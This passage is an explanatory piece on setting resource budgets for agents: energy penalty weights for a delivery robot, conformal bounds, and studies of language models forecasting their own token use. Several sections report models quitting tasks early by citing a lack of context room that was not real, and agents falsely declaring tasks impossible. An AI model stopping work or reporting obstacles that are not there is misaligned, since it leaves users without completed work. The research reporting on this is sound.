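These errors can produce the same symptom. Suppose the delivery robot's battery runs out at three every afternoon. If the meter shows 80 Wh of use and the battery held 100 Wh, the meter is missing a fifth of the consumption. If the meter agrees with the battery but jobs forecast to use 20 Wh used 25 Wh, the forecasts are too low. If the meter and the forecasts are both accurate, the robot accepted too many jobs because its price for energy was too low. It makes sense to check the meter first because the other two checks rely on it.

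### When the penalty weight goes out of date

With a 100 Wh battery and a weight of 0.15 per Wh, the robot does jobs A, B and C, its best plan. If a customer adds job E, which is worth 12 and uses 40 Wh, the robot chooses A, B, C and E at that weight, but they need 130 Wh. The weight has to rise to between 0.2 and 0.3, where the robot drops C and earns 31 with 90 Wh. If only C and D are available, 0.15 is too high, and the robot skips D and returns with 60 Wh unused. An ageing battery can also make the weight too low. At 85 Wh, A, B and C no longer fit, although the jobs haven't changed.

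The weight should also change with prices. If it represents the cost of electricity and the tariff doubles, the weight should double. A weight per token should likewise change when the provider changes its prices, unless consumption is already measured in money at current rates.

If a program compares each job with a price, the operator can reset the weight by changing one number. A neural network has to be retrained before a new weight takes effect, unless it was trained to respond to many weights, as in the method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues.

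An operator who knows of a change in advance, such as a new tariff or battery, should reset the weight at once. For gradual changes, the interval between reviews depends on how noisy the records are. If σ is the standard deviation of daily use and δ is the smallest shift worth correcting, the shift stands out from chance after about

n = (2σ/δ)²

days. With σ = 8 Wh and δ = 5 Wh, that is about ten days. Resetting every day would mostly follow random variation, while a sudden shift of 16 Wh would stand out after one day.

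The log of declined jobs gives a more direct test. If the robot turned down a 30 Wh job and returned with 40 Wh left, the price was too high that day. One such day is weak evidence that the price is generally too high, since it can be sensible to save energy for a better job even if none comes. If it happens most days, the price should come down.

### When the meter no longer matches real use

Comparing the gap between metered and actual energy use on different days helps to identify its cause. Suppose the robot works five hours a day. On a busy day the meter records 60 Wh and the battery loses 70 Wh, and on a quiet day the meter records 40 Wh and the battery loses 50 Wh. The gap is 10 Wh on both days, which suggests that the meter leaves out a constant draw of 2 W. If the battery had lost 75 Wh and 50 Wh instead, actual use would have been 1.25 times the metered figure on both days, and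 a wrong constant in the power model would be more likely.

If a meter under-reads every action's consumption by 20%, the effect on the agent's incentives is the same as setting the penalty weight too low, and raising the weight by 25% would correct it. The forecasts and the battery reading would still need to be corrected separately. If the meter under-reads only some actions, as DoubleBee's does when a wheel stalls, no single weight can fix the incentives, because the penalty on those actions would still be too small relative to the others.

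For software agents, the gap is often between tokens and money. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* breaks down the bills of a coding agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent resends its conversation history with every call. The provider discounts this repeated text steeply, but there was so much of it that it was still the largest cost in every phase of the work. A token count would miss this cost if it included only newly written tokens, and would overstate it if it weighted all tokens equally.

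### Testing an upper bound

Suppose the robot's operator gives each job an energy bound that it should stay within 90% of the time, and the bounds hold in 70 of 100 jobs. Correct bounds would hold in 90 jobs on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so chance can't explain the result and the bounds are too low. A result of 86 would be within normal variation. Ten jobs would give little evidence, because correct bounds would hold in seven or fewer of them about 7% of the time. If the bounds hold in all 100 jobs, they are almost certainly too high, and the robot is holding back energy it could use.

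To correct the forecasts, the operator divides actual use by forecast use for each past job and sorts the ratios from smallest to largest. If the 90th percentile is 1.3, nine jobs in ten used no more than 1.3 times their forecast. The operator then multiplies new forecasts by 1.3, so a forecast of 20 Wh becomes a bound of 26 Wh. For small samples, the operator can be slightly more cautious by using the ratio in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of past jobs. That is the 91st of 100 ratios, or the 19th of 20. With fewer than nine jobs, no ratio has that position, so the records can't support a 90% bound.

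The corrected bounds will cover about 90% of the old jobs by construction, so they can only be tested on new jobs. The method assumes that new jobs resemble old ones. If a fifth of all jobs take place in rain, a multiplier of 1.3 could cover 97.5% of the dry jobs and only 60% of the wet ones, and still reach 90% overall. The bounds would then fail too often in a rainy month. Separate multipliers for wet and dry days would fix this. The robot's choices can also make new jobs differ from old ones. If it picks jobs because their forecasts are low, it will pick a disproportionate number whose forecasts are too low.

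Correcting forecasts with past errors in this way is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that don't assume any particular distribution. Their usual guarantee is about the long-run rate of misses, so a short run can still have too many. Even an exact 90% bound misses more than ten times in about 42% of sets of 100 jobs. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) calculates how much looser the bounds must be to keep the running number of misses within a fixed allowance at all times, even when the forecaster knows the distribution perfectly. Over T forecasts, the expected total of this extra looseness grows at least as fast as log T at a date fixed in advance, and at least as fast as √T at the worst moment picked in hindsight.

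If a token cap stops a run at 20,000 tokens and its bound was 30,000, we can't tell whether the bound would have held. Leaving such runs out makes the bounds look better than they are, because long runs are the most likely to hit the cap. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats them as a third outcome, alongside correct and incorrect answers, and predicts the probability of each outcome for a given budget. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) studies bounds that a program updates from run to run while it cuts some runs short. It proves that average coverage stays at the target, up to some correction terms, and also limits expected resource use. A simpler remedy is to let a random sample of runs continue past the cap.

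### How well language models forecast their own use

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* asked eight models to predict their token use on 500 coding tasks. Each model could inspect the code and run commands before it answered. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, so the predictions accounted for at most about 15% of the variation. All eight models tended to underestimate their use, especially of input tokens, which ran into the millions. Making the prediction cost more than twice as much as doing the task for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, but less than 6% of the task's cost for GPT-5.2.

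A multiplier can correct the tendency to predict too little, but the operator still won't know which tasks will consume a lot. With a correlation this low, a bound that holds for 90% of tasks will be far too loose for most of them.

The models' stated ranges are also too narrow. Ouyang and colleagues compared 90% intervals on repeated runs of the same tasks. Before a run started, the agents' own intervals contained the true total 52.7% of the time. The TokenCast forecasting program widens its intervals according to its errors on separate tasks. Its intervals were about twice as wide as the agents' and contained the true total 82.0% of the time, a large improvement but still short of 90%. For the tokens remaining partway through a run, the agents' intervals contained the true number 77.0% of the time and TokenCast's 91.2%.

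Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast how many more tokens an agent needed to finish a box-pushing puzzle. After training, the model correctly judged whether the puzzle was still solvable about 90% of the time, up from 25.5%. Its forecast intervals contained the true number of tokens 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. Training it to give intervals 1,000 tokens wide raised this above 90%, but their midpoints were then off by 170%. Training helped more on some other tasks, but models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of their score.

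Forecasts of time err in a different direction. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Two small open models underestimated the time, and their estimates had no significant correlation with the actual times. On six longer tasks that used tools, the estimates were off by a factor of 5 to 10. After completing tasks that had taken ten minutes, GPT-4o estimated that they had taken 30 seconds.

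A model has no access to its own speed, which depends on the hardware and server load, so a correction measured on one system may not suit another. A developer who sets budgets in both tokens and seconds needs a separate correction for each. These studies tested models from 2024 to mid-2026, and newer models may do better.

### Finishing early because a limit seems near

An agent that misjudges its remaining supply may stop while it still has plenty. The best-known reports concern the context window, the amount of text that a language model can take into account at once. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model, running in the company's coding agent Devin, took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of room in the window. Its estimates of the tokens left were precise but consistently too low. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

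Reminders at the start of the conversation weren't enough, so Cognition repeated them at the end of the prompt. It also enabled a million-token context window but capped use at 200,000 tokens, and the model then behaved normally. These are a developer's observations, without counts or a controlled comparison.

Anthropic saw the same behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Summarising the earlier conversation didn't stop it, so its engineers cleared the context window and gave a new agent a written handover. The problem had largely gone in the next model they tried, Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight" on that model. This evidence is also anecdotal, but it suggests that a correction for a model's misjudgment can go out of date, just as a penalty weight can, so it is worth testing each new model without the correction.

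Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured the behaviour on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk. All the puzzles fitted within the models' limits. The researchers counted a failure as anxious if the model gave up and cited a lack of room.

| Model | Share of failures that were anxious |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
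| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

After controlling for model and puzzle size, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when the reasoning expressed this worry, and correct answers were 54% longer. Part of the accuracy gap follows from the definition, which includes giving up, since a model that gives up can't be right. Sonnet 4.5, the subject of the anecdotes, was among the least affected models on the puzzle, so these results may not carry over to long coding sessions.

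Models that expressed the worry overestimated their token use by 24%, while the others underestimated theirs by 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues suggest that the overestimates cause the early stopping. But they asked for the estimates after the model had finished, so it is unclear which caused which.

They also trained GPT-OSS-20B on correct solutions that didn't mention a lack of room. On seven-disk puzzles, the rate of detected anxiety fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or one more puzzle out of 30. Most of those puzzles were evidently too hard for the model whether or not it gave up. On five-disk puzzles, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. Training on all correct solutions, including the anxious ones, lowered five-disk accuracy to 46.7%.

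### Showing the model a running budget

One response is to tell the model how much of its budget is left. Liu and colleagues did this for searches with their Budget Tracker. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, several Claude models are automatically told the size of their context window at the start and how much remains after each tool call. Sonnet 4.5 is one of them and still stopped early, so correct figures may not be enough to prevent the problem. These figures may also explain why Cognition's larger window worked, since the model would have been told it had much more space.

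Newer Claude models, from Opus 4.7 on, don't receive these updates. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes how developers can instead set a budget for a whole task, which the model sees as a countdown. The budget is advisory, but a separate hard cap limits the output of each request. Anthropic recommends first measuring token use without a budget, then setting the budget at the 99th percentile of that use and testing higher and lower values. It gives no figures for how well the countdown works.

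The countdown includes each new piece of text only once. In Anthropic's example of three requests, it falls by 19,000 tokens, while the requests and responses total about 36,000. The countdown works for pacing, but a developer who used it to estimate the bill would be badly wrong. It can also overstate how many tokens remain, because it returns to the full budget if the developer's own program shortens the conversation partway through a task without passing on the remaining amount.

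In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) tested whether a live reading of context use is enough. Their agents could see what share of the context window they had used, and could replace old parts of the conversation with summaries. When told to consider summarising only at 85%, most models waited until about that point. Without that instruction, Kimi K3 first summarised at a median of 29% of a 128,000-token window, and Claude Opus 5.5 at 16%. DeepSeek V4 Pro started at 40% of a window twice that size. The instruction made less difference to when GPT-6.1 Sol summarised.

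At window sizes of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than with ordinary automatic summaries, a difference of only about seven questions on the 90-question test. GPT and Opus showed no comparable loss. A reading of the supply therefore works better with a rule for when to act on it.

Kimi K3's training included penalties for overly long runs, and Devoto and colleagues suggest that these may have taught it to save tokens even when it has room. They didn't test this. If they are right, a length penalty in the reward can lead a model to keep saving tokens when they are no longer scarce.

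### Running out and stopping too soon

How cautious a forecast should be depends on what each error costs. Suppose a job is worth v, and running out during it costs S and earns nothing. If p is the probability of running out, the job is worth starting when (1 − p)v is more than pS, or

p < v/(v + S)

If rescuing the stranded robot costs 60, the robot should start a job worth 3 only if the risk of running out is below 4.8%. A 90% bound is therefore not cautious enough, and the operator needs at least 95.2%. A coding agent that saves its work and can resume with a new budget may lose only 2 by running out, so it can accept a risk of up to 60% for a job worth 3.

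The harm from leaving supply unused also varies. The robot could have used the energy it holds in reserve for another delivery. Leaving tokens unused in an advisory budget does no harm, so starting at the 99th percentile is reasonable, as long as the larger budget doesn't lead the model to use more tokens on easy tasks.

When an agent can declare its task impossible, the developer has to weigh the tokens saved against the successes lost. In tests by Lin and colleagues, GPT-5.2 Instant saved the most tokens this way but also gave the most false alarms, in 6.6% of its judgments during successful runs, while Claude Opus 4.7 saved the least and gave the fewest, at 2.2%. A long run involves many such judgments, and one false alarm is enough to end it. If a stopping rule saves $30 in tokens over 100 runs but loses three successes, it is worthwhile only if each success is worth less than $10. Requiring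 a second declaration before stopping would probably reduce false alarms but save fewer tokens.
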